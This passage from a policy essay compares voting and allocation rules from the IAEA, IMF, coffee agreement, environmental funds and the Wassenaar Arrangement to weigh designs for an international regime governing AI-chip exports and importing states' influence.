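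- If the board approves, the state promises not to use the material for any military purpose and accepts inspections. The supplier must then deliver "without delay", and it cannot choose which project receives its material.
- If the state breaks the agreement, the board can suspend supplies and call for the return of what it has already received.

The Statute also forbids the agency to attach political or economic conditions of its own to this help. Suppliers would thus have set the total quantity, while a board on which importers also voted would have decided by simple majority where it went. None of the proposed chip regimes offers importing states as much say.

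The system hardly operated. *Looking back*, a 1987 memoir by Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, explains that by 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material and competitive nuclear power was still far off, so the agency would have had few customers. Politics made matters worse, and in 1958 the board met six or seven times, often for a week of acrimonious debate on questions such as who should represent China.

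Governments could also bypass the agency through bilateral agreements. The United States had changed its law in 1954 to allow civilian nuclear cooperation with other countries, according to an IAEA timeline, so it could sign such agreements before the agency existed. It had 43 of them when Time published *Science Lost Momentum*, which blamed the United States for the agency's "paralysis". American officials disliked the prospect of Russians on the agency's inspection teams scrutinizing them. The receiving countries were also happy to avoid the agency because they could get help faster from the supplier.

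The agency's main role became inspection. From 1963, American and Soviet views on inspections converged, and the agency could take over checks that supplying countries had made themselves. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* adds that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance while nuclear energy was doing well and gave it more to do after accidents and breaches of the rules.

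Unlike uranium, chips have plenty of customers, which helps the case for shared allocation. But scarcity also lets suppliers get more in return for their chips, so they have less reason to hand them over to an international board. The other obstacles would probably recur. The United States would not want Chinese inspectors in data centres full of American chips, and governments that can negotiate with it directly, as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates can, may prefer that to waiting for an international board to vote.

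### A board for AI chips

Applied to chips, the IAEA's rule might read as follows:

> Each year the outgoing board shall designate for the next board the ten members most advanced in AI chip technology, plus the most advanced member in each area not represented among the ten. The General Conference shall elect 22 more board members by area. Each board member shall have one vote.

The drafters would then have to define "most advanced", which the IAEA has never managed to do. In 1988 a working group tested six ways of dividing seats between areas, including population, nuclear power, uranium production and budget contributions, and decided that no single factor would work. The following year three experts, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, drew up a points system, which is reproduced in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995). Assessors would give each country a mark of up to 7 in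 seven fields and multiply each mark by a weight. The nuclear power industry and the fuel cycle had weights of 7, safety and research 5, international collaboration and other nuclear uses 3, and uranium production 1. The highest possible score was

7 × (7 + 7 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 217,

and uranium could contribute only 7 points of it.

Governments could not agree on this test or any other in 1995, so the board kept designating members in alphabetical order and avoided having to decide which state ranked tenth. One proposal that year would have added two seats, informally reserved for South Korea and Ukraine. South Korea's supporters had asked for an extra seat rather than one already held by another state, presumably because no sitting member would give one up. South Korea still had no designated seat in 2025–26.

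Two years later governments had a long list of indicators, from the number of reactors to the number of patents. The list had a fair amount of support, but governments could not agree on how to weight the indicators, according to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997). They were also divided on whether to count payments to the agency and a state's non-proliferation commitments at all. A chip board would similarly have to decide whether to give states credit for enforcing export controls.

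There are at least four plausible tests for chips: design, fabrication, chip-making equipment and data-centre capacity. The table shows which states might gain or lose a seat under each. Its areas come from the IAEA's 1997 draft list, and its entries are rough judgements based on where the leading firms, plants and data centres are. "Designated" covers both the top ten and the area leaders.

| State | Design | Fabrication | Equipment | Data centres |
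|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China, Japan, South Korea | Designated | Designated | Designated | Designated |
| Netherlands | Must win election | Must win election | Designated | Close |
| Singapore | Designated | Designated | Designated | Close |
| Malaysia | Must win election | Must win election | Must win election | Close |
| United Arab Emirates | Must win election | Must win election | Must win election | Close |
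| India | Depends on Israel's area | Depends on Israel's area | Depends on Israel's area | Designated |
| Brazil | Designated | Designated | Designated | Designated |
| Indonesia, Thailand | Must win election | Must win election | Must win election | Must win election |

The Netherlands has a secure claim to a seat only if the test counts chipmaking equipment, even though its government can hold up the world's supply of leading chips. Brazil has a seat under every test because no Latin American country is likely to be in the top ten and Brazil would probably rank first in the region. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have a chance only if the test is data-centre capacity.

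India's seat could depend on which area Israel is assigned to. The 1997 list put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. If Israel ranked among the world's ten most advanced states, that area would already have a designated member, and India would have to reach the top ten itself or stand for election. A recent informal proposal places Israel in Western Europe, so India could keep its seat as the most advanced state in its area.

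Taiwan would rank first for fabrication, but it is missing from the table because the IAEA admits only states that belong to the United Nations system or that its members approve. The government in Taipei sat on the board as China in 1963, but Beijing has held the Chinese seat since 1984. A chip board that followed this practice would exclude Taiwan.

Combining the tests would bring back the argument over weights. Suppose that assessors give the Netherlands 7 for equipment and 3 for data centres, and give Malaysia 1 and 5. If equipment has weight *e* and data centres have weight *d*, Malaysia comes out ahead when

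*e* + 5*d* > 7*e* + 3*d*, or *d* > 3*e*.

Data centres would have to count more than three times as much as equipment. Supplier states would be unlikely to agree to that, and they would have most of the seats on the first board.

Data-centre capacity is the test that favours importing states most, but suppliers could affect the result, since a country that cannot get export licences cannot build much capacity. The treaty would also have to specify whether an American-owned data centre in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's capacity, based on location, or towards that of the United States, based on ownership. Since the November 2026 rule favours American-owned data centres in Malaysia, that choice could decide whether Malaysia gets the seat.

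The elected seats would not solve the problem for South-East Asia. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, four of the five countries that the November rule named, share the South East Asia and the Pacific area with Australia and New Zealand. That area can rely on one designated and one elected seat, with a chance at the two floating ones. If Singapore had the designated seat and the five others took turns in the elected one, each would serve two years in ten.

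A better rule for compute-importing states would reserve some board seats for the largest chip importers, much as the first IAEA board reserved two for uranium producers. Malaysia would then have a claim to a seat because it depends on foreign chips, without having to outrank the Netherlands in technology.

### What a seat is worth without supply

By 1973 elected members had a majority on the IAEA's board, but the board had very little material to allocate. Because the Statute let suppliers decide how much to offer, no supplier needed a veto. If the United States lost a vote on where to send uranium, it could offer less the following year. This probably helps explain why the nuclear powers agreed to simple majorities. They also had less to fear from a vote from the 1960s on, when the agency's staff generally brought proposals to the board only after consultations had shown a consensus.

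The same would happen with chips if suppliers remained free to sell bilaterally. A board could approve a cluster for Indonesia, and the US Commerce Department could still refuse the licence. For a vote on allocation to matter, suppliers would have to commit chips in advance. They might pledge a fixed pool each year and keep control of the rest. A pool of 100,000 H100-equivalents, twice the Diffusion Rule's usual national cap, could supply twenty national clusters of 5,000 each. The fuel reserve in Kazakhstan works this way on a modest scale, since the agency owns the material and does not have to ask a supplier for it.

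Board seats can matter even if the board does not allocate chips. The IAEA's board appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, and recommends the budget. It also decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement, and must report a breach to the UN Security Council. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a similar finding would determine whether a country could buy large numbers of chips. If importing states held a majority, they could stop a supplier from using the agency's standards to shut out a country for unrelated reasons.

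Importing states on the board could not make a supplier sell to a country that had passed the agency's assessment. That would require a separate obligation, stronger than the general promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without one, a board seat would protect an importing state from an unfair judgement by the agency, but the supplier would still decide whether to ship.

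## Weighted voting and the stalled reform of IMF quotas

Every member of the IAEA's board has one vote. States that supply AI chips may prefer a system that gives more votes to those who contribute more, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has done since the 1940s. The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members has a quota, a sum of money with four functions, according to the IMF's *16th General Review of Quotas* (2023):

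- It is the most that the member has to pay into the Fund.
- It largely determines how many votes the member has.
- It limits how much the member can ordinarily borrow. In 2023 the IMF raised the usual limits to 200 per cent of quota in one year and 600 per cent in total.
- It sets the member's share whenever the IMF issues special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency. The IMF also uses the SDR as its unit of account.

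Each IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, or 0.09 per cent of the total (Yaregal 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452, almost a third, are basic votes. Basic votes made up about 11 per cent of all votes when the IMF was founded but only about 2 per cent by the 2000s, because the number per member was fixed while quotas grew. A reform agreed in 2008 stopped the decline by setting them at 5.502 per cent of the total.

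The IMF works out what each member's share of quotas ought to be from a formula, which an IMF paper proposed in 2008:

CQS = (0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)ᵏ

CQS is the calculated quota share, and each variable is the country's share of the world total. Y is GDP, weighted 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. O is openness, the sum of the country's payments to and receipts from abroad. V is the variability of the country's receipts and capital flows, a rough guide to how likely it is to need a loan, and R is its official reserves. The exponent k is 0.95, which narrows the gap between large and small members. If one country's raw share is 200 times another's, its calculated share is about 153 times as large. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

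Governments negotiate the actual quotas and treat the formula as a guide. The two can drift a long way apart.

### The 85 per cent threshold

Most daily business, such as approving a loan, needs half of the votes, but major decisions need 85 per cent. The United States has 16.49 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it is the only member that can block a major decision alone. Japan and China come next with about 6.1 per cent each, followed by Germany with 5.3 and France and Britain with 4.0 each. The members of the European Union hold about a quarter of the votes, so they could also block a major decision if they all voted together. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the five countries named in the American chip rule of November 2026, have a little over 5 per cent between them.

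According to the IMF, changing quotas requires 85 per cent of the votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. Other members therefore cannot cut a country's quota against its will, and the 85 per cent threshold also prevents them from diluting the American share by raising everyone else's quotas.

### Two reforms and one missing signature

In December 2010 IMF members agreed to double total quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota share to large emerging economies, with China gaining the most. The United States' share of votes was to fall from 16.73 to 16.48 per cent (IMF 2010), so it would keep its veto.

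Even so, the reform took more than five years to come into force. American law requires Congress to approve any change in the US quota, and Congress delayed, although the reform would reduce the US share by only a quarter of a percentage point. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that most members had accepted the reform by April 2015 and that American approval would be enough to complete it. Congress approved it that December, and the key amendment took effect on 26 January 2016.

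The next increase avoided redistribution. In December 2023, at the end of the sixteenth general review of quotas, governors approved a 50 per cent rise for every member, taking total quotas from about SDR 476 billion to SDR 715 billion. Because all quotas grow in proportion, vote shares stay almost the same. Tran (2024), in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*, notes that the governors left the harder question of relative shares unresolved. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, which explains the plan to an American audience, lists keeping the US veto among the plan's main features.

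That was still not enough to get the quota increase through Congress. A US spending bill passed in March 2026 left it out, and the request then reappeared deep in an appendix to the president's next budget, according to the journalist David Lawder. In May the IMF's board gave members another six months to consent, until 15 November 2026. The same decision extended the deadline for increases agreed in 2010, which some members had apparently still not taken up, though the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) does not name them. In mid-October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still trying to get Congress to approve the increase. The board can extend the period any number of times, so missing a deadline would delay the increase but not cancel it.

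Realignment, the redistribution of shares, has moved even more slowly. In 2024 ministers promised to have possible approaches ready by June 2025. *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025), by the campaign group Bretton Woods Project, notes that by the following spring this had become a "set of principles" due in 2026. The IMF (2026) published the principles in April. They call for shares that better reflect the world economy and protect the poorest members, while avoiding "excessive change" for any member in a single review. They also state that members disagree about the 2008 formula and have agreed to develop a new one.

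The existing formula's results help explain the demand for a new one. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques calculate in *A Challenging Imperative* that if the IMF applied the formula strictly to all quotas, the American share of votes would fall to 13.99 per cent, ending the veto, and China's would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 per cent. Many of the poorest countries would also lose votes because their economies have grown slowly. Raising basic votes would help most developing countries but reduce China's share. No single reform therefore suits all developing countries, and the same would be true of importing states in a chip regime.

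In October 2026 Bessent insisted that any quota realignment be based on a new formula, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, also called for a new formula that month, but wanted it quickly and with a timetable, as TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议* reported. The two are very unlikely to want the same formula. In *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) list American and Japanese reluctance to give China a much larger role among the main obstacles to reform. They expect members to see the next review, due in 2028, as illegitimate if it changes neither the formula nor the shares.

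Even a successful review might not change much. The 2010 reform raised China's quota share by a little over two percentage points, and China is now almost eight points below its calculated share. At that rate, it would need three or four more reviews, held about five years apart, to reach today's calculated share.

Finance ministers from the BRICS group of emerging economies again asked for a stronger voice in September 2026, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). Since its recent enlargement, the group has had roughly 17 per cent of IMF votes, enough to block a major decision if its members act together. But blocking power does little for states that want change, because the IMF's rules keep existing shares in place until those who benefit from them agree to give them up.

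Importing states in a chip regime should therefore treat the first distribution of votes as close to permanent. A promise to revisit it after five years would be worth little if the revision needed US consent. Importing states would do better to seek a treaty that recalculates votes automatically, as coffee agreements once did.

### Equal totals for buyers and sellers

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to keep up the price of coffee. It gave exporting countries 1,000 votes as a group and importing countries another 1,000. Each country had five basic votes and could hold no more than 400 in total. Exporters divided most of their remaining votes according to their export quotas, and importers divided most of theirs according to their average imports over the previous three years. The council redistributed the votes every year, so a country that bought more coffee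 gained votes without negotiating for them.

Most decisions needed a majority of the votes on each side, counted separately, and setting the export quotas needed two thirds on each side. The United States bought around half of the world's coffee exports at the time and held 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes, so it could block any two-thirds decision on its own. The drafters anticipated this. If only a few countries on one side had stopped a measure, the council could vote again within two days and then a third time. If only one country still blocked the measure, it passed.

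The quotas were in force for most of the 1960s and again for most of the 1980s, and importers helped enforce them by checking certificates of origin on incoming coffee. Exporters got around the quotas by selling their surplus to countries outside the agreement, often at steep discounts. The system broke down in July 1989 because members could not agree on how to divide the quotas. The United States wanted a larger share for the mild coffees of Central America, and Brazil would not accept a smaller share for itself. Coffee prices roughly halved within a few months.

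The coffee agreement kept its votes up to date but could not do the same for its quotas. When its members failed to agree on quotas, coffee traded freely, whereas American export controls would still apply if members of a chip regime failed to agree. Importing states that voted down a bad quota might therefore end up with a worse rule from Washington. An equal share of the votes would be worth much more if suppliers also agreed not to impose controls that the regime had rejected.

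The coffee rule also requires each country to be either a buyer or a seller. The United States would be hard to classify in a chip regime because it is the leading supplier and its companies also buy the most AI chips. If it joined the importers, it might take 400 of their 1,000 votes. The treaty would therefore have to classify any state that can block exports as a supplier, however many chips it imports.

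### Double majorities in environmental funds

The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries, combines the voting rules of the IMF and the United Nations. When governments restructured the fund in 1994, donors wanted votes weighted by contribution and developing countries wanted one vote per country. They compromised on a double majority, which applies when the council cannot reach consensus. A decision then needs the support of members representing 60 per cent of the participating countries (at least 112 of about 186) and 60 per cent of the contributions. Developing countries or the largest donors can block a proposal if enough of them oppose it together, but no single donor has given the 40 per cent that a veto would require.

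The council has 32 seats, 16 of them for developing countries, 14 for developed ones and two for Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It seems never to have held a formal vote. The rule probably still matters in negotiations, because each side knows it cannot outvote the other. However, it does not cover how much donors choose to give. In 2005 the council adopted a system that allocated money partly by how well countries had performed, which many developing countries disliked. The United States had pressed for it during talks on refilling the fund. A chip supplier could similarly bargain by offering a larger pool if the board changed its criteria.

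Contributions to the facility count cumulatively, so a country that gave generously in the 1990s keeps its voting weight even if it now gives less. A chip regime that counted every chip a supplier had ever pledged would similarly favour its founders. Counting only pledges from roughly the past three years would be better.

The fund set up under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, does not weight votes. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee, and the chair alternates between the two groups. To pass in a vote, a measure would need the support of two thirds of the members present, including a majority of each group. If all 14 members voted, a measure backed by all seven members of one group and three of the other would have the ten votes needed for two thirds, but it would fail because it lacked a majority in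 the second group.

This committee also seems to have settled everything by consensus. It has approved about $4 billion to help developing countries replace the chemicals, and almost all production of them worldwide has ended. The voting rule was only partly responsible, since substitutes became available and the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it. But the rule helped to bring in China and India, which had held back until developed countries agreed to the fund in 1990. Developed countries needed both in the treaty because they could otherwise have gone on to make the chemicals in large quantities. Few chip-importing states could cause suppliers as much trouble by staying out of an agreement.

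### Counting who decides

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring influence by counting the cases in which a proposal would pass with a member's vote and fail without it. The Banzhaf index is that member's share of all such cases, counted across all members.

Suppose a chip regime has six members. Three suppliers hold 40, 20 and 15 votes, and three importers hold 10, 10 and 5. Together, the importers have a quarter of the 100 votes.

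The five members other than the largest supplier can each vote yes or no, which gives 32 combinations. If a decision needs 51 votes, the largest supplier decides the result in the combinations where the others' yes votes total between 11 and 50.

- In four combinations they have too few votes, even with its help: nobody says yes, only the smallest importer does, or only one of the two larger importers does.
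- In two combinations they do not need it: all five say yes, or all but the smallest importer do.
- That leaves 32 − 4 − 2 = 26 deciding cases.

The importers do much worse. An importer with 10 votes decides the outcome only when the other members voting yes have between 41 and 50 votes. This happens in four combinations: 40 + 5, 40 + 10, 20 + 15 + 10 and 20 + 15 + 10 + 5. The smallest importer decides only when the others voting yes have exactly 50 votes. This happens twice, when only the largest supplier and one of the larger importers vote yes. The suppliers with 20 and 15 votes decide six cases each, although the first has a third more votes.

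If a decision needs 85 of the 100 votes, at most 15 can be missing. Only seven groups can pass it: all six members, all but the 15-vote supplier, all but one importer (three groups), and all but the smallest importer and one of the two larger ones (two groups). The two largest suppliers belong to all seven groups, so each has a veto and their power is equal.

The third rule requires 51 votes and four of the six states. Any group of five or six members can pass a measure. Of the 15 possible groups of four, 11 have enough votes. Each of the other four leaves out the largest supplier and one other member with at least 10 votes. Every member of a winning group of four is needed, which gives 11 × 4 = 44 deciding cases. Groups of five add eight more. The largest supplier decides in four of the groups that include it, and in the group that leaves it out, the four members other than the smallest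 importer each decide.

| Member | 51 votes | 85 votes | 51 votes and four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier with 40 | 26 | 7 | 14 |
| Supplier with 20 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Supplier with 15 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Importer with 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Importer with 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Importer with 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| All deciding cases | 48 | 26 | 52 |
| Largest supplier's share | 54% | 27% | 27% |
| Importers' share | 10/48 = 21% | 7/26 = 27% | 22/52 = 42% |

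Under the 85-vote rule, each importer decides fewer cases than before, and the importers' share of power rises from 21 to 27 per cent only because the largest supplier loses even more. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites similar findings about the IMF, where American voting power exceeds the American share of votes but declines steeply as the required majority rises. A high threshold also makes the regime slower to act. Of the 64 ways the six members could vote, 30 pass a measure under the 51-vote rule, 18 under the double majority and only seven under the 85-vote rule.

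The double majority doubles the number of cases that a 10-vote importer decides and triples it for the smallest. The three suppliers, with 75 votes, could pass anything under the 51-vote rule, but the double majority also counts states, so they now need at least one importer. They would probably look for the easiest one to win over. If the importers always voted together, the suppliers could pass nothing without them, and the importers' share of power would rise to 50 per cent. Under the 51-vote rule, voting as a bloc would reduce their share from 21 to 17 per cent.

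The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic. The Netherlands and Japan will agree with the United States more often than China will, and importers that compete for a fixed supply of chips will often disagree with each other. The index is more useful for comparing voting rules before anyone knows what the disputes will be.

Like a veto, a double majority requirement makes decisions harder to pass, so importing states would have reason to want one for new export controls and to fear one for releases of chips.

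### What should earn votes

Governments tend to favour whichever measure gives them the most votes. In the 1944 IMF negotiations, the United States argued for economic size, Britain for trade with its empire and France for the population of its colonies, according to T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF*. In a chip regime, the likely measures are production, purchases, population and compliance.

Weighting votes by **production** would reassure suppliers, but countries carry out different steps of it. Counting finished chips would favour Taiwan, counting company revenue would favour the United States, and neither would give the Netherlands much weight. A government could raise its count by subsidising a packaging plant for chips made elsewhere. The figures would also go out of date quickly. The IMF (2025) released quota data in September 2025 that ran only to 2023, a delay that matters little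 for GDP. If a country's output of computing power doubled every year, two-year-old data would show only a quarter of its current output.

Weighting votes by **purchases** would give importing states influence in proportion to how much the rules affect them, as in the coffee agreement. But purchase figures are easy to inflate. Most of the chips in Singapore's sales figures never enter the country, and a chip sold through Singapore to Malaysia might count for both countries. Colodenco and colleagues criticise the IMF's openness variable for similar double counting, which they say favours rich countries. Counting installed chips would be more accurate, but it would require inspections and, as with board seats, a choice between crediting the country where the chips are located and the country of their owner.

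Refused licences would distort this measure too. A country denied chips this year would have fewer votes next year, when the regime decided whether to keep refusing it. The treaty could prevent this by counting refused licence applications, up to some limit, though buyers would then be tempted to apply for more chips than they wanted.

**Population** is hard to fake and changes slowly. Using it to weight votes would help countries such as Ethiopia that have little compute but may need more, but would leave Singapore and the United Arab Emirates with almost no votes. India has about 240 times as many people as Singapore. The drafters could compress this difference more strongly than the IMF's formula does, for example with an exponent of 0.5, which would give India about 15 times as many votes as Singapore. Suppliers would still be unlikely to accept population as the main measure, because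 it has nothing to do with making chips or preventing their misuse, and because it would put China near the top.

Weighting votes by **compliance** would reward states for stopping smuggling and reporting where their chips are, but compliance is hard to measure. A customs service that finds many diverted chips might be unusually honest or work in a country with a lot of smuggling, and a government that wanted a good score could search less. If supplier states did the scoring, they would effectively be handing out the votes. It would be safer to make compliance a condition for voting, so that a state could lose its votes for a time after a serious breach but could not earn extra ones. The IMF has a similar rule, under which members with 70 per cent of the votes can suspend the voting rights of a country that persistently fails to meet its obligations.

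Whichever measures the drafters chose, they should avoid using one number for several purposes, as the IMF does with quotas. The book chapter *IMF quotas* argues that the four functions of a quota are incompatible and that combining them has undermined the system. For example, a poor country may need large loans but can afford only a small contribution. Similarly, a country's votes in a chip regime should not determine how many chips it can buy. If they did, every dispute about voting would also be a dispute about supply, and the states that already had the most chips would have the most votes to protect their share.

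## Consensus rules and the single-state veto

Only the United States has enough votes to block a major IMF decision alone, but any member of an export-control group can block a decision because these groups work by consensus. They are supplier clubs, meaning informal groups of exporting states that agree on common control lists and apply them through national law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A common list of controlled AI chips would normally belong under Wassenaar.

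### How the two clubs work

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of talks that followed India's nuclear test of 1974 and now has 48 members, including China and Brazil. Wassenaar has 42, including Russia and India but not China. All five countries that the American chip rule of November 2026 singled out are outside Wassenaar. The two clubs follow much the same procedure:

1. Members agree on the control list by consensus. At Wassenaar they can usually add items only once a year, and an addition can take up to three years even in good conditions, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from a Washington research institute.
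2. Each government puts the list into its own law and decides on licence applications alone.
3. A government that refuses a licence notifies the other members. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), members report most dual-use refusals in summary twice a year. For the most sensitive items they report each refusal within 60 days, giving the buyer, the quantity, the stated use and the reason.
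4. If the buyer then tries another member, that government checks the earlier refusals before it decides.

The clubs have different rules on undercutting, which means approving a sale that another member has refused. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a government should first consult the one that refused, but may still approve the sale. A Wassenaar member can approve the sale without consulting anybody. It has to tell the other members, within 60 days, only if the item is on one of the sensitive lists and the refusal was in the last three years.

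Suppose the Netherlands refuses to let a Malaysian company buy a chipmaking tool, and a Japanese firm makes a similar one. Under the nuclear rule, Japan would have to talk to the Dutch, who could press it to refuse as well. The Wassenaar rule is better for Malaysia because Japan could let the firm ship the tool and report it afterwards. But this helps only if a second seller exists, and the best AI chips often have only one. The Malaysian government would not see the Dutch notice of refusal under either rule, because members keep the notices confidential.

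Members of both groups therefore have a veto over the list but not over individual sales. Any Wassenaar member can keep a type of chip off the common list, but it cannot stop the US government from approving a shipment of H200s to China or make it approve one to Brazil. Membership also gives no right to buy from other members.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

An earlier group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), gave each member a veto over individual sales. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Governments could approve some less sensitive exports on their own. To sell any other listed item to the bloc, a member had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could block. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States opposed exceptions for the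 Soviet Union for most of the next decade, so a French or Japanese company could lose a sale because the US government objected.

CoCom had no treaty behind it, so a government could in principle have ignored a refusal. The US Battle Act of 1951 discouraged this by threatening to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that allowed controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, as Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* recounts.

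In November 1993 the 17 members agreed to close CoCom, and it ended the following March. The members kept using its lists nationally while they negotiated a successor. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, and 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996.

The founders gave up the power to stop one another's sales and no longer named a target, since Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states". In return they got a much wider membership. Kumar's Völkerrechtsblog essay treats the change as an imperfect improvement, because more states took part, the lists were public and members reviewed them regularly.

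The move from CoCom to Wassenaar greatly increased the influence of CoCom's former targets. Moscow, whose purchases any of 17 governments could block under CoCom, could block changes to every member's control list under Wassenaar. Most importing states gained much less. A state has to produce or export arms or industrial equipment to join, and Wassenaar has no observer status for the others, so they can read the lists but have no part in writing them.

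### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Russia has vetoed the addition of emerging technologies to the Wassenaar list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Members' discussions are confidential, so there is no public record of each veto. The best evidence comes from the items that other members later controlled on their own. In 2025 the European Union added such items to its own list. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, EU states had supported controlling these items, but Russia's veto had blocked them. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* mentions high-performance computing chips, etching equipment for chip factories, metal 3D printers and high-temperature coatings among the additions. If these accounts are right, Russia blocked controls on advanced chips and some of the machines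 that make them, along with much that has little to do with AI.

Wassenaar members still agree on changes to some controls. At the December 2025 plenary, they revised the entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Chips do not appear in the statement. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

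Russia's objections are only one reason that Wassenaar has no common rule on AI chips. The United States imposed its October 2022 controls alone and aimed them at China, and Wassenaar's founding text would not have allowed a rule aimed at one country. Even without Russia's objections, a common rule could have taken until 2025, and by then Nvidia had replaced the chips that the first controls covered.

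### Matching controls outside the club

Wassenaar's list is a minimum, and members may control more. Several have adopted matching controls without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for more of its chipmaking equipment, and Japan did the same for 23 types. By the time the EU acted, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands had national lists of emerging technologies.

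Under EU law, once one member state has notified an item on its national list, any other may also require a licence for it without a vote. The Commission published the latest compilation of these lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

Adding blocked items to the common EU list was harder. The Commission can update that list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes, but Russia was preventing Wassenaar from agreeing on any such commitment for these items. In May 2025 the member states in effect made a Wassenaar commitment without Wassenaar's consent. They informed the Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items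 (Annex 1)* (2025).

The EU has since used this route again. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the next update would cover more advanced computing chips and equipment for making and inspecting masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography. The update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a day after the new American chip rule. Britain amended its lists effective 1 December, subject to parliamentary procedure (Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026)).

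Russia's veto kept the items off the common list, but the other 41 members could still control them, so it did not free any chips for export. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, links the vetoes to a growing number of states controlling the blocked items themselves. Malaysia or Brazil could use a seat in such a group to block a common control, and then face an identical one from each supplier.

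Even with Russia left out, the rest of the group has not acted quickly or together, since each supplier state can still refuse to follow the others. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal in 2023 on deep ultraviolet lithography, the generation of chip-printing machines before the most advanced one. The Netherlands did not extend its licence requirement to the older models until September 2024. According to Just Security, Chinese firms stockpiled those models in the interval and later used them to make chips more advanced than the machines were designed to produce.

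Some members of the US Congress want to end such delays. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 240 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The Commerce Department would then claim authority over the exports of any ally that had not done so. The Dutch cabinet opposes the bill as an infringement of Dutch sovereignty. On 30 November the EU told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

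European governments can resist because the United States needs their cooperation, an advantage that importing states lack. A new group might not include importing states. Just Security, for example, calls for a "CoCom 2.0" made up entirely of suppliers (the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan), starting with chipmaking equipment. This would give Taiwan a place it lacks in Wassenaar, and six states could probably agree faster than 42.

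### Which way the default runs

An ally that does nothing currently keeps its own export rules. Under the MATCH Act, allies could still say no, but those that did would come under American export rules.

Under a consensus rule, a single member can preserve the existing position by objecting to a change. Under a reverse veto, a measure takes effect or stays in force unless members agree to stop it, so it needs only one supporter. The World Trade Organization has used a reverse veto for its dispute rulings since 1995. Before then, the losing country could block a ruling. Now a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, which has never happened. UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 through a similar rule, which allowed one permanent member of the Security Council to prevent sanctions relief from continuing.

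A hypothetical chip regime has 20 members, including the United States and Malaysia. The United States proposes requiring a licence for all AI chips bound for Malaysian data centres, and Malaysia objects.

| Rule | If Malaysia alone objects | If everyone except the United States objects |
|---|---|---|
| The control starts only if all members agree | No control | No control |
| The control starts unless all members agree to stop it | Control starts | Control starts |
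| An existing control lasts until all members agree to lift it | Control stays | Control stays |
| An existing control lapses after two years unless all members agree to renew it | Control ends | Control ends |

Malaysia has one vote and takes the same position in every row. It can defeat the other 19 members under the first and fourth rules, but it loses under the second and third even if 18 of them side with it.

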